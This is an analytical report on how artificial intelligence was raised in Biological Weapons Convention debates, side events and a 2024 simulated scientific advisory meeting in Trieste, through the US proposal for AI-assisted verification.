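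Finding no mention of AI in three papers is weak evidence about how often national working papers mentioned it. If a proportion *p* of all papers mentioned AI, the chance of finding no mention in *n* papers picked at random would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 78% with two papers, or 95% with one. Even with random sampling, the results would be compatible with AI appearing in three quarters of the earlier papers and nine tenths of the later ones, or in none at all. The three papers were the ones whose texts were easiest to obtain, not a random sample.

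The two totals also count different kinds of papers. The earlier one covers only MX2 and the Review Conference, while the later one includes papers on every topic at the Working Group and the annual meetings. Many of the later papers are statements of one or two pages, whereas the MX2 papers were about science. Even a complete search might find that the share of papers mentioning AI fell after 2022 simply because so many of the later ones were about money, procedure or Ukraine. The number of mentions might still rise over the same period because governments were submitting more papers.

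Comparing papers of the same kind by the same government would avoid most of these problems. Two such pairs are the American science surveys of 2018 and 2023 and the British lists of examples from 2023 and 2024, though both British lists date from after ChatGPT. Comparing the debate statements of 2023 and 2025 would show whether governments that wrote of "advancing technologies" in 2023 had begun to name AI by 2025.

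## Debate and expert presentations in the meeting room

Between 2018 and 2025, observers reported discussion of AI in two of the Convention's science debates. In July 2019 Eleonore Pauwels, an invited expert, spoke about AI, cyber technology and biology. In August 2023 AI came up often during three days of discussion, in examples about designing drugs, altering pathogens and detecting outbreaks. The observers did not name any state that raised AI on either occasion or report any remark about chatbots.

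| Debate | AI in observers' accounts | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| MX2, August 2018 | No | – |
| MX2, July–August 2019 | Yes, as one of several converging technologies | Pauwels, an invited guest |
| MX2, September 2021 | None known | – |
| Ninth Review Conference, general debate, November 2022 | No | – |
| Working Group, August 2023 | Yes, for drugs, pathogens and disease detection | Speakers not named |
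| Working Group, August 2024 | No | – |
| Working Group, December 2024 | None known | – |
| Working Group, August 2025 | Only in Guthrie's own commentary | – |

Most of this evidence comes from Guthrie's daily reports, which summarize a day or more of speeches in about two pages. A "No" in the table means that Guthrie did not mention AI, though a delegate may have.

### Gene editing in 2018

Michael Møller, the director-general of the UN Office at Geneva, welcomed delegates to the first MX2 on 9 August 2018. In his speech, *Biological Weapons Convention; 2018 Meeting of Experts on Review of Developments* (Møller, 2018), he spoke of "frontier technologies" whose impact crosses borders and institutions, and quoted the Secretary-General's concern that many advances were speeding up "the design and acquisition of new weapon technologies". The prepared text published by the UN does not mention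 AI, though it would not include any improvised remarks.

Two presentations opened the general review of science, according to BWPP's *MX report 4* (2018). The United States invited Gigi Gronvall to speak about its working paper on gene editing. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, who had chaired a US National Academies panel on synthetic biology, then spoke as a guest of the meeting. He listed four factors for judging how worrying a new capability is: how easy the technology is to use, how well it would work as a weapon, what resources and expertise the user has, and how far others could limit the damage. These factors suit software as well as gene editing, but the report does not mention anyone applying them to software.

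Ten delegations spoke after the two talks. Guthrie picked out four developments from the discussion: CRISPR, gene drives, cheaper and more accurate gene sequencing, and metabolic pathway engineering. He did not mention AI, machine learning or bioinformatics, although interpreting sequencing results requires software.

The second day dealt mainly with genome editing. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, the Netherlands said that an attacker was more likely to use a natural organism than an engineered one over the next five years, and France agreed. A government that held this view had little reason to worry yet about software for designing pathogens. Later that day, an expert from the UN committee that oversees Security Council resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, raised "intangible transfers" of technology, in which knowledge or files are shared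 but no goods cross a border. Sending someone an AI model would be one, but Guthrie's short summary does not include the expert's examples.

Møller's speech therefore does not mention AI. The only evidence of what the delegations said is Guthrie's summaries, which are weaker evidence because he gave most speakers a few words or none.

### Eleonore Pauwels in 2019

The next year's chair, Yury Nikolaichik, reordered the agenda so that MX2 began on 31 July with "any other" developments. He wanted delegates to have "the freshest information about events in other platforms" before they discussed codes of conduct. Pauwels, of the Wilson Center in Washington, therefore spoke first. Jonathan Forman of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then spoke about its scientific advisory board, and Maurizio Barbeschi of the World Health Organization about foresight. Delegates asked so many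 questions that the three talks filled most of the morning.

Observers described Pauwels's subject in different ways:

- Guthrie, in BWPP's *MX report 4* (2019), called it "the interface between biosciences and cybertechnologies".
- A student who attended for the disarmament website The Trench wrote that Pauwels spoke about the convergence of AI, cyber development and biotechnology. The account is in The Trench's *Experiences of a student at the Meetings of Experts* (2019).
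- Reaching Critical Will's *Report on the 2019 Meetings of Experts of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2019), from the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, refers to "new hybrid security threats" arising from the same three fields. It adds that participants acknowledged how poorly the international community understood these threats.

Nikolaichik's summary also lists these three fields in almost the same words. The only sentence on AI in the papers attached to the official 2019 report therefore very probably comes from an invited expert's talk, although the chair presented it as something the meeting had discussed.

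According to Guthrie's combined account of the three talks, "convergence" can mean much more than overlap, and some combinations of biology and cyber technology will change the world for better and for worse. Guthrie also reported that many of the results will be complex hybrid systems that do not fit traditional categories. Pauwels probably made this point, since Reaching Critical Will also used the word "hybrid" to describe her subject. Such systems are awkward for arms control because separate treaties cover biology and chemistry, and neither was written to cover computing.

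The official report records that fourteen states parties took part in the discussion under this agenda item, but a state could be counted without having mentioned AI, because the item also covered science advice and foresight. All the positions that Reaching Critical Will attributed to particular states were about advice. China, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the United States were among those willing to consider a scientific advisory board. The United Kingdom and India leaned towards a review mechanism, Cuba doubted that a board was practical, and Iran opposed creating a committee.

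### How a guest's words can become a state's

The most detailed account of the AI threats described at the 2019 meetings is a magazine article, *Experts Face BWC Tensions, Developments* (Mackby, 2019). It reports that "one U.S. presentation" described several dangers linked to cybersecurity. Someone could use an automated laboratory to edit a pathogen's genes so that it infected people more easily or resisted vaccines and antibiotics. AI malware could destroy or contaminate stocks of vaccines and of cell or immune therapies. Someone could also use machine learning to disrupt the medical information in a hospital's network.

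Mackby did not name the speaker, who was probably Pauwels. The examples match Pauwels's subject, and neither Guthrie nor Reaching Critical Will mentioned another talk like it at MX2. Mackby introduced the passage with a warning from "some experts" about new technologies, whereas elsewhere in the article she referred to US and UK officials or simply to the United States. She may have meant only that the speaker came from an American institution. The US government's working paper for MX2 that year, on assessing risks, does not mention AI.

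The match is not proven, because Mackby covered two weeks of meetings and the United States or an American institute could have given a similar presentation on another day.

If Pauwels gave the talk, a reader who takes "U.S." to mean the government will wrongly conclude that it had taken a detailed position on AI. A list of states that raised AI would then include the United States in 2019, years before it proposed using AI for verification. The speaker's status matters more than nationality. At the 2018 meeting, Gronvall and Imperiale, both Americans from universities, spoke under the same agenda item. Only Gronvall's talk is evidence of what the US government was willing to put forward, because Gronvall was presenting a US government paper and Imperiale was a guest.

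The examples are quite different from today's worries about AI and biology. These accounts don't describe a model that designs organisms or a chatbot that gives advice, so the convergence framing fits the talk best. Only the automated laboratory would help anyone make a biological weapon, and automation need not involve AI. The two examples that do involve AI are cyberattacks on medicine. Malware that ruins a vaccine store could leave a population less able to withstand an attack, but it is not clear that Article I would cover it.

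### What the daily reports can miss

The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in Guthrie's account of the Pauwels talk. The closest he came was the remark about using machine learning to defend cyber systems against machine learning. Anyone who searched his 2019 report for AI would find nothing and might conclude that the subject had not come up, although two other observers and the chair all recorded it. This single case does not show how often such omissions happened, but it shows that the daily reports could cover a whole presentation on AI without using the term. The absence of AI from the reports for 2018, 2022 and 2024 is therefore weak evidence that it was not discussed.

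Speakers' names have also become harder to find. In 2018 Guthrie listed the delegations that spoke under each agenda item. In August 2025 he wrote in a CBW Events report that so many had spoken in the debate on cooperation that "listing them would take up too much space". The fuller lists therefore date from the years when AI hardly came up.

Guthrie writes that he makes a conscious effort to be objective, and he generally puts his own comments in square brackets or under a separate heading. In December 2025 he gave the wrong number of annexes in the draft report, then corrected it the next day and apologised for "rapid drafting and sloppy editing". Canada's foreign ministry helped pay for his reports on the 2022 Review Conference and the August 2023 session, though he states that he alone is responsible for their contents.

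Some meetings are closed to observers altogether. Guthrie does not specify which informal meetings observers were allowed to attend, so a reader often cannot tell how much of the discussion he heard.

Recordings can fill some of these gaps. UN Geneva's *BWC Ninth Review Conference* (2022) is a recording of the afternoon of 29 November with a timed list of speakers, which begins with Ecuador just after 15:08. Guthrie's list for that day puts Ecuador in the middle, directly after the Holy See, which is consistent with a lunch break between the two. This gives limited support to his list of who spoke.

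The UN also publishes searchable transcripts made by speech-recognition software, but warns that they are not official records. The transcript of the United Nations' *8th Meeting, 6th Session of the Working Group* (2025) gives the name of Daniel Feakes, the head of the Implementation Support Unit, as "Mr. Daniel Fix" and spells "intersessional" as "intercessional". A search for a two-letter abbreviation such as "AI" could easily miss a mention, and researchers would have to check any important passage against the recording.

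### The last debates before ChatGPT

The evidence for these years is weakest for the September 2021 meeting. Delegates probably spent much of their time on the subjects of their working papers, since states usually introduce their own papers aloud. No remark on AI from the floor is known, but there is too little evidence to tell whether anyone made one.

The general debate at the Ninth Review Conference is much better documented. More than 80 states parties gave national statements on 28 and 29 November 2022, and others spoke through groups such as the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement. The national statements ended the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they show what governments chose to raise just before chatbots became widely known.

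Science was a popular theme, and according to BWPP's *The second day* (2022), nobody disputed that it was changing fast. Almost every statement on the subject favoured some kind of regular review. Iran stressed that a review "should have tangible results for developing states". Several delegations also wanted a science officer in the Implementation Support Unit. BWPP's account of the first two days does not mention AI.

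That absence is slightly stronger evidence than the one in 2018, because Guthrie was looking for changes since the previous conference. In BWPP's *The opening of the Review Conference* (2022), he noted that gender had become prominent after hardly coming up in 2016. He would probably have noticed if many states had raised AI too, though he could still have missed a sentence or two in a handful of speeches.

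In their *Joint NGO Statement* (2022) to the conference, 17 organisations and 87 individual experts warned that "technical barriers to developing biological weapons continue to erode". Later warnings about chatbots make a similar claim, but the 2022 sentence could equally refer to cheap DNA synthesis, gene editing or the spread of biological training.

### AI in the August 2023 debate

The Working Group discussed science measures from Friday 11 to Tuesday 15 August 2023. AI was the speakers' most common example of how advances outside biology could alter the risks and benefits for the Convention.

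BWPP recorded that AI could find new and cheaper ways to develop drugs and to make pathogens more infectious or more resistant to treatment. It also recorded that AI could look for patterns in health data and pick up signs of an outbreak earlier than existing systems.

The first two fall mostly under the design-tool framing. They describe the same ability used for opposite ends, which is the dual-use argument that delegations had made about gene editing in 2018. Disease detection belongs to the treaty-tool framing, though Guthrie presented it as a general benefit and did not connect it to checking whether states comply. All this treats AI as a way of working on drugs and pathogens, which is closer to biology than the 2019 talk of AI as a threat to vaccine stores and hospital networks.

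In Guthrie's account, speakers raised concerns about wider access to biology, which they attributed to lower costs. Many activities had become far cheaper, so more industries used biological techniques and some people could carry out their own experiments. Guthrie does not report any speaker linking these concerns to language models or discussing a chatbot that coaches an untrained person.

Guthrie wrote only that examples "were cited", so it is unclear who made the remarks on AI. Besides delegates, the speakers included experts from the World Health Organization, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the InterAcademy Partnership, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the International Atomic Energy Agency, as well as two from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a body concerned with coming scientific advances. Any of these experts might have brought up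 AI, but the questions put to them were largely about how advisory bodies choose topics, appoint members and pay for their work, which makes it somewhat more likely that delegations made the remarks.

Guthrie noted that there were long pauses because the meeting had more time than delegations wanted to use. The Working Group then spent Wednesday on the proposed science mechanism. BWPP's *Discussions on the possible S&T developments review mechanism* (2023) covers the mechanism's structure, membership, topics and funding without mentioning AI. One suggestion was for the mechanism to start with a broad review of the science relevant to the Convention before taking up individual topics. After the previous three days, such a review would have been hard to write without covering AI, but Guthrie did not report anyone making that connection.

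### The science sessions of 2024 and 2025

A year later, the Working Group discussed science for about six hours on 21 and 22 August 2024. About a quarter of the discussion was open only to states parties. In the open part, according to Guthrie's reporting for CBW Events, delegates talked about committee structures, minority opinions, costs and the procedure for adopting the mechanism. Many thought five years between Review Conferences was too long to wait when science was moving quickly. AI would have been an obvious example, but Guthrie did not report anyone using it.

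Delegates at the December 2024 session were due to discuss the mechanism on 10 December, the seventh working day. By then they had Meyer's draft decision to debate. UN Geneva's *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention Fifth session* (2024) is a recording of that morning's meeting with a timed speaker list. No remark on AI is known from that session, but the recording would be a much better way to check than the daily reports.

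Delegates at the sixth session discussed science on 13 August 2025. Several speakers complained that existing arrangements did not review science effectively and asked for closer, constant vigilance. Others linked responsible innovation to the right to peaceful uses under Article X. Some delegations wanted "technology-agnostic" wording, which may have discouraged speakers from focusing on any one field. CBW Events did not mention AI in its account of the debate.

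Three group statements dealt at least partly with science. South Africa spoke for the African Group, Uganda for the Non-Aligned Movement, and China for itself, Brazil and Pakistan. China, Brazil and Pakistan had put forward the Tianjin Guidelines together in 2021, so their statement may well have been about codes of conduct. Guthrie did not describe what any of the three groups said about particular technologies. Together the groups represented a large share of the membership, so a sentence on AI in one of their statements would have mattered more than one from a single delegation.

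The debate ended early. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 14 August, Meyer told delegates that they seemed to have "exhausted" the topic and asked whether anyone still wanted to speak. The meeting then moved on to confidence-building. Some delegates had left during the day to help colleagues negotiate a plastics treaty, which may have reduced the number of speakers, but a government that wanted to talk about AI could still have done so.

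### UN officials and chairs

UN officials have spoken at most of the major meetings. Neither their speeches nor a chair's opening remarks commit any state. Meyer, for example, is a Brazilian ambassador, but he does not state Brazilian policy when he speaks as chair.

For several years these speeches dealt with science in general terms. In a video message to the 2022 Review Conference, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to ensure that nobody exploited scientific advances for hostile purposes. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke after him about institutions, resources and compliance. Guthrie does not mention AI in his summary of either speech, or in his summary of a message to the August 2025 session from Helen Clark, the former prime minister of New Zealand.

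In December 2025 Nakamitsu told the Working Group that rapid advances in science brought opportunities for health and agriculture but also "serious security challenges". Meyer, opening the same session, said he wanted to prevent disease-based weapons from ever appearing, "whether conceived with old tools or with new ones". He complained that the Convention's budget still reflected a twentieth-century view of biological warfare. Neither speaker named AI in the passages that CBW Events reported, though both could have had it in mind.

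Meyer did mention AI eight months later, when he opened the ninth session on 17 August 2026 with his remark about AI-designed viruses. According to CBW Events' *report 2026-8* (2026), he also saw "important opportunities for scientific and medical progress" in combining AI and biology. He then warned of a possible gap between these capabilities and governments' ability to understand and control them, and told delegates that closing it was why their work mattered.

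As chair of the negotiation, Meyer had a reason to make it sound urgent, but his remark is more specific than anything in the reported debates of 2023 because it refers to something researchers had already done. Delegates still spent the rest of that day disagreeing over paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer adjourned early, saying he was "really disappointed".

Guterres discussed AI in a video message to the tenth session on 7 December 2026. He said that the tools behind promising breakthroughs were also making the destructive power of biology "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before". He urged delegates to agree on their report that week and to give the new mechanisms enough staff and money. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* emphasises AI in its headline, but it quotes him on AI together with "advances in biotechnology and other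 innovations", which is mainly the convergence framing. Guterres came closer than Meyer to the concern about chatbots, because "accessible" refers to how many people could do harm. However, design software or cheaper laboratory work could also widen access, and the quoted passages do not mention language models.

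## Side events and the trial run of a scientific advisory body

In February 2024, 38 specialists from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, to simulate a meeting of a scientific advisory body, which the Convention does not have. They discussed AI and judged two kinds, biological design tools and large language models, highly relevant to the treaty. Their report is the earliest known document connected with the Convention's meetings to treat language models as a separate subject. The participants did not represent governments, however, and the side events that institutes held in Geneva dealt much less with language models.

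### Side events before ChatGPT

On 3 December 2018, the day before that year's Meeting of States Parties, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a one-day Global Forum at the UN in Geneva. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder, paid for it, and the Implementation Support Unit helped arrange it. No government sponsored the event, though Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, the Macedonian diplomat who chaired the annual meeting, gave the opening speech.

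Most of the talks were about synthetic biology. Patrick Boyle of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described how automation was helping biologists work on a larger scale, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, discussed the difficulty of screening requests for dangerous sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Global Forum on Scientific Advances* (2019) uses the term "artificial intelligence" only in the biography of the keynote speaker, Jason Matheny, which lists it among the subjects that White House committees had covered.

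Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. One of its programmes detected outbreaks weeks early by tracking web searches, social media and cancelled dinner reservations. This resembles the treaty-tool framing, but without any mention of AI. Matheny also warned that a single biologist with a few years' savings might now be able to kill millions of people, because of the falling price of DNA synthesis rather than advice from software. Delegates in Geneva heard about the danger from lone individuals four years before ChatGPT gave people a new reason to worry about it.

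Three months later, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gave AI much more attention. *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019) examined how 3D printing, AI and robotics might each converge with biology. It presented AI mainly as machine learning that finds patterns in biological data, such as which genes contribute to a disease or which patients will respond to a treatment. One possible military use was predicting how soldiers would react to biological enhancement. The report also cautioned against exaggerating the danger, because using these technologies to make weapons still took expertise that most people lacked.

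The German Federal Foreign Office funded the study, which recommended a scientific advisory board for the Convention. That summer Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed an advisory forum to MX2, though the study did not necessarily prompt their proposal. Eleonore Pauwels is a firmer link between the study and MX2. She wrote one of the study's three background papers and then gave the MX2 talk on AI in July 2019. Government-funded research may therefore have influenced the chair's sentence on AI that year.

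The known launch events for *Bio Plus X* took place outside the BWC. SIPRI announced the study on 14 March 2019 in *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons*, and InDepthNews reported that the institute presented it the next day at an arms control conference in Berlin. No 2019 side event about it in Geneva is known. SIPRI returned to the study on 2 December 2022, in connection with a side event on awareness of biological risks that it held with the British government at the Ninth Review Conference, and observed that much had changed since 2019. ChatGPT had been released only two days earlier, so the hosts cannot have planned the event around it.

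Work presented at a side event can occasionally reach the formal meeting. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, once used a side event to present two frameworks for judging the risks of emerging biotechnologies. Yury Nikolaichik, who chaired MX2 in 2019, then invited the presenters to repeat their findings in the plenary.

### The online meeting of November 2023

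Three of the Partnership's member academies had already held a roundtable on science advice beside a BWC preparatory meeting in April 2016. By 2023 most proposals were for the hybrid model, and the Partnership and the US National Academies decided to try out both of the model's bodies.

The organisers simulated the open body online on 14 November 2023, running the same programme twice to suit different time zones. Over 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The agenda (InterAcademy Partnership, *Virtual Meeting on a Scientific Advisory Body*, 2023) set aside 35 minutes each for the benefits of AI, its risks, and deciding what to ask the smaller group in Trieste. James Revill of UNIDIR and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London each served as rapporteur for one session.

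One aim of the exercise was to learn how an advisory body would choose its topics. But the organisers chose AI themselves because machine learning had attracted so much attention that year, as they acknowledged in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body Procedural Report* (2024). They left it to the open meeting to narrow the topic.

There is little sign that the November meeting narrowed the topic, which was the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity. The Trieste meeting kept both and added international cooperation, and its participants raised many of the same points as the online group. The November meeting was a weak test of choosing a question, the stage that delegations found so hard to agree on in the Working Group, because participants had only 35 minutes and no government pressed for a different question.

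### Two days in Trieste

The in-person meeting took place on 27 and 28 February 2024. The participants came from all five UN regional groups, and the organisers invited 20 observers to follow online. They looked first for scientific credentials in participants and then for a balance of region, gender and career stage. They found some participants through the academies, and states parties suggested others. Everyone's name tag had a personal name instead of a country's.

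Peter McGrath of the Partnership chaired the meeting, with vice-chairs from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland. One rapporteur, Kayhan Azadmanesh, came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran. Jonathan Forman, who had spoken at MX2 in 2019 for the chemical weapons organisation and by then worked at an American national laboratory, played the part of science adviser. The Ugandan vice-chair, Peter Ahabwe, was also a Friend of the Chair for the Working Group's science topic in the real negotiations.

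Three briefings opened the discussion. Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg spoke about the treaty and noted that few regulations on AI existed anywhere. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria described practical uses of AI in South Africa, such as software that monitors pests by analysing images. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham covered language models, biological design tools and laboratory automation, drawing on a 2023 report she had written with colleagues for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-governmental organisation in Washington.

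Participants then split into two groups, which each considered the potential benefits and harms of AI, first for biotechnology and international cooperation and then for security. Forman drafted the report overnight, and the participants discussed and edited it the next day before accepting it informally. The organisers estimated that an established board would need about a month for this stage. The draft agenda, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), had allowed for a two-page summary, but the published text is ten pages long.

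### Findings on risks and benefits

In the InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), participants started from the premise that AI tools produce digital outputs. Turning a design into a biological material still requires a laboratory, production equipment and skilled staff. The United States had argued much the same about gene editing in its 2018 working paper.

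The participants were most specific about the danger of protein design. Software that helps design protein drugs could also help design toxins or infectious proteins such as prions. The participants called this a capability "with immediate relevance to the BWC". They also thought AI might help someone redesign a known pathogen to cross between species.

However, they noted that protein design tools did not yet scale up to anything as complex as a virus or a microbe, and that good biological data was scarce. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. They expected some of the limits to ease, and by August 2026 the Working Group's chair was telling delegates about viruses that researchers had designed with AI.

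Participants also recognised disinformation as a "tangible challenge". For example, someone with no laboratory could use AI to produce research papers with false data about a biological threat, which might mislead the people responding to an outbreak or investigating a suspected breach. Observers did not mention this risk in their accounts of the August 2023 debate.

Many of the benefits belong to the treaty-tool framing:

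- If governments were willing to put their annual declarations in a common digital space, AI could help to review and summarise them.
- AI could screen orders for synthetic DNA and help investigators to trace the source of an attack.
- It could look for suspicious patterns in purchases and publications, although it would probably not be able to establish anyone's intent. Such monitoring might also infringe privacy and human rights.

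The third point is a difficulty under Article I because a vaccine maker's purchases may look the same as a weapons maker's. Participants also asked what a biological weapon looks like once AI is involved. An inspector can recognise the components of a bomb, but AI is an enabling tool with many other uses.

### Language models and design tools

The participants distinguished language models from design tools and credited them with different abilities. Wheeler explained that AI tools could gather technical information, put it into plain language for non-experts, and help with programming and planning experiments. The participants listed "hallucinations", or false statements presented as fact, among the weaknesses of AI in general. They listed narrow range and an inability to handle whole organisms as weaknesses of design tools.

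The distinction became less clear when participants turned to threats. Their detailed examples of misuse all involve designing or modifying something biological. They were concerned that AI could lower barriers to dangerous agents for "both State and Non-State actors", but did not specify which tools would do this. They treated plain-language help for non-experts as a useful ability, and nobody seems to have considered that a chatbot might coach an untrained person in misuse. One passage even describes language models by their ability to analyse large amounts of biological data, which is closer to bioinformatics.

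As a follow-up, participants suggested a temporary working group with the same emphasis. It would cover protein design and redesigned pathogens, and include experts in virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI models. Such a group could also have studied chatbots, but the main question about chatbots is how much they help novices, and virology is not the obvious expertise for measuring that.

A similar question was whether automated laboratories would "deskill" biology, as some people expect, by removing the need for manual skill. The participants answered that the work calls for engineering and programming skills instead, because somebody has to keep the robots running.

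### Where the participants disagreed

The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The published text therefore gives opposing views without names, and often without indicating how many people held each.

The clearest contradiction was over inequality. Participants suggested that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by helping them share and analyse information, but also that it could widen the gap because using it well takes money and expertise. The published explanation is that the first discussion had considered only access to the tools, not the cost of running them.

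They also differed over controls. Some feared that too much regulation would harm biosecurity, while others warned that controlling access to reduce risk could keep useful tools from some countries. This applies the old Article X argument directly to AI, which no working paper from these years is known to do. The argument remains unsettled in the formal talks. Stiefel and Essix's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (NTI, 2026) lists controls on transfers among the most contested issues at the August 2026 session.

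A third disagreement was over how much attention AI deserved. Some saw AI as a potential "game-changer" for biosecurity. Others pointed out that traditional agents might be easier to obtain and use, and that worrying about AI could therefore distract governments from more likely threats.

### What the rehearsal could test

The exercise showed that scientists from countries with hostile relations, including Iran and the United States, could accept a joint text on AI after two days of work. It also revealed practical requirements that a negotiator might overlook. The organisers had to secure visas for participants and look beyond the life sciences for people who understood AI, because microbiologists alone would have struggled with the subject.

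The trial run could not show how the same people would behave if they answered to governments, because the participants had no instructions. The report also made no formal recommendations, by design, and it is much easier to agree that somebody raised a point than to agree on what states should do about it. An expert in the real mechanism might hesitate over the passage on protein design if it could later be used to justify export controls, especially if the expert came from a country under sanctions. Under the consensus rule drafted for that mechanism, one such objection could make agreement harder.

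The InterAcademy Partnership called the results "compelling evidence" that a two-part mechanism was feasible and beneficial. The evidence for feasibility is reasonable, since the organisers ran both parts and produced a report. The evidence that having two parts is beneficial is much weaker, because the organisers never tried a single body for comparison and the overlap between the two discussions suggests that the first added little. The draft agenda set aside 45 minutes for participants to discuss whether the meeting was realistic and whether the online stage had added value, but the published verdict is the organisers' assessment of their own project.

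### How the results reached delegates

The Partnership presented the exercise on 11 December 2024 at a lunchtime side event during the Working Group's fifth session. According to *BWC*, the InterAcademy Partnership's news item about the event, 26 people attended in person and more than 50 watched online. Attendees in person included people from Australia, China, India, Pakistan and the European Union. Speakers included Ahabwe and Gjorgjinski, the diplomat who had opened the 2018 Global Forum. Representatives of Iran and Pakistan asked about the advisory body's possible roles and challenges.

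The news item mentions AI only as the example on which the organisers had tested the mechanism. The speakers concentrated on why the Convention needed an advisory body, how the hybrid idea had developed and what Uganda had learned from scientific advice during COVID-19. This focus was timely, because delegates had received a draft decision on the mechanism three days earlier. But it meant the findings on language models and protein design, by then almost ten months old, got little visible attention.

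The International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, also worked on the design of the mechanism. In 2024 it began a project with the Implementation Support Unit and advertised for experts in the life sciences, AI, and the social sciences and humanities, offering each €2,000. The resulting advice (International Science Council, 2025) called for a credible body with broad geographic diversity and gender balance.

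### AI side events, 2023–2026

NTI held the first known side event in Geneva devoted to AI. The United Nations' *NTI Bio* (2023) dates it to 8 December 2023, the last day of the Working Group's third session. NTI's invitation, *BWC Side Event*, uses the design-tool framing. It describes AI that helps people "to engineer living systems", with vaccines among the benefits and a global biological catastrophe as the worst outcome. The speakers were to summarise recommendations from a recent NTI report, apparently the one that Wheeler used in Trieste. Wheeler's talk covered language models, so the December event may have too, but the invitation does not mention them.

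NTI held another event over lunch on 13 August 2025, during the sixth session and on the first day of the formal science debate. The event was on the AIxBio Global Forum, NTI's platform for experts, officials and companies concerned with AI and biology. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) lists speakers from the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Emerging Technology Solutions and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. They were to discuss a statement urging governments, companies, scientists and funders to protect biology against misuse.

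In late 2025 the emphasis shifted to using AI to support the treaty. SIPRI held a closed workshop on this on 20 and 21 November with British government funding. On 11 December it hosted a side event with the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, opened by the British diplomat Sarah Telford. According to SIPRI, the panel discussed AI alongside robotics, data analytics and distributed ledgers (shared records that are hard to alter). SIPRI had published studies of how such tools might help with high-containment laboratories and export controls. The American event on AI-assisted verification followed on 15 December.

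The UN programme's entry for 12 February 2026, *BWC Industry and AI* (United Nations, 2026), gives a title, time and room but no organiser. The title suggests that companies were a subject of the event, or perhaps took part in it. In August 2026, UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held two discussions alongside the ninth session, one on the design of the advisory mechanism and one on how technology could support the Convention (UNIDIR, 2026). Because the Unit serves all states parties, its co-hosting gave these discussions a more official character than most side events.

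| Date | Main host | Government co-host | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2018 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | None | Only in a speaker's biography |
| 8 December 2023 | NTI | None named | Engineering of living systems |
| 11 December 2024 | InterAcademy Partnership | None named | Test subject for the advisory body |
| 13 August 2025 | NTI | None named | Risks where AI and biology meet |
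| 11 December 2025 | SIPRI | United Kingdom | Tool for the treaty |
| 15 December 2025 | United States | – | Tool for verification |
| 12 February 2026 | Not named | Not named | Linked with industry in the title |

Both events with a known government host were about using AI to support the treaty, while NTI held its events on misuse without naming a state partner. Governments may find it easier to publicly support a helpful use of AI than a warning that could lead to calls for regulation. With so few events, the pattern could also be chance.

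### Whether side events took up language models first

Side events did not clearly take up AI in general before the formal meetings did. The chair of MX2 wrote about AI in 2019, and the BioWeapons Prevention Project recorded it as a common example in the August 2023 debate. The first known side event on the subject came almost four months after that debate, though an earlier one may have been missed.

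Unofficial work probably did address language models before official work. The Trieste participants named them in February 2024, and no formal document or observer's account from before the end of 2025 is known to do so. But Trieste was a separate meeting in another country, and none of the invitations to the Geneva side events mentions language models. The American and British surveys of science came out in August 2023, six months before the Trieste meeting, so the order would also change if either turned out to discuss chatbots.

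## The United States proposal for AI-assisted verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". American officials repeated the offer in New York in October and in Geneva in December, and in March 2026 one of them told the Senate that the government wanted the system soon. There is no public record of a technical plan, a partner country, a budget or a trial.

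### The speech and why it was a surprise

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. He blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic and said that many countries were continuing risky research into bioweapons and man-made pathogens. He was worried about laboratory research and presented AI as part of the remedy. He added that AI "also can be dangerous", but he gave no example and did not mention chatbots.

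The White House published neither the prepared text nor an explanation of the plan. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, worked from video of Trump's speech. He concluded from Trump's pace and phrasing that the promise of a verification system was scripted, so the administration had presumably approved it, while the remarks on AI's benefits and dangers were improvised. Zanders also passed on an unconfirmed rumour that Robert Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had pressed for the passage late in the drafting, which would explain the lack of background papers.

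Trump added to the confusion with a garbled statement that the effort, or perhaps the Convention, "is going to be meeting with the top leaders of the world". The Washington Times (2025) reported that a meeting with world leaders would follow, but there is no record of one.

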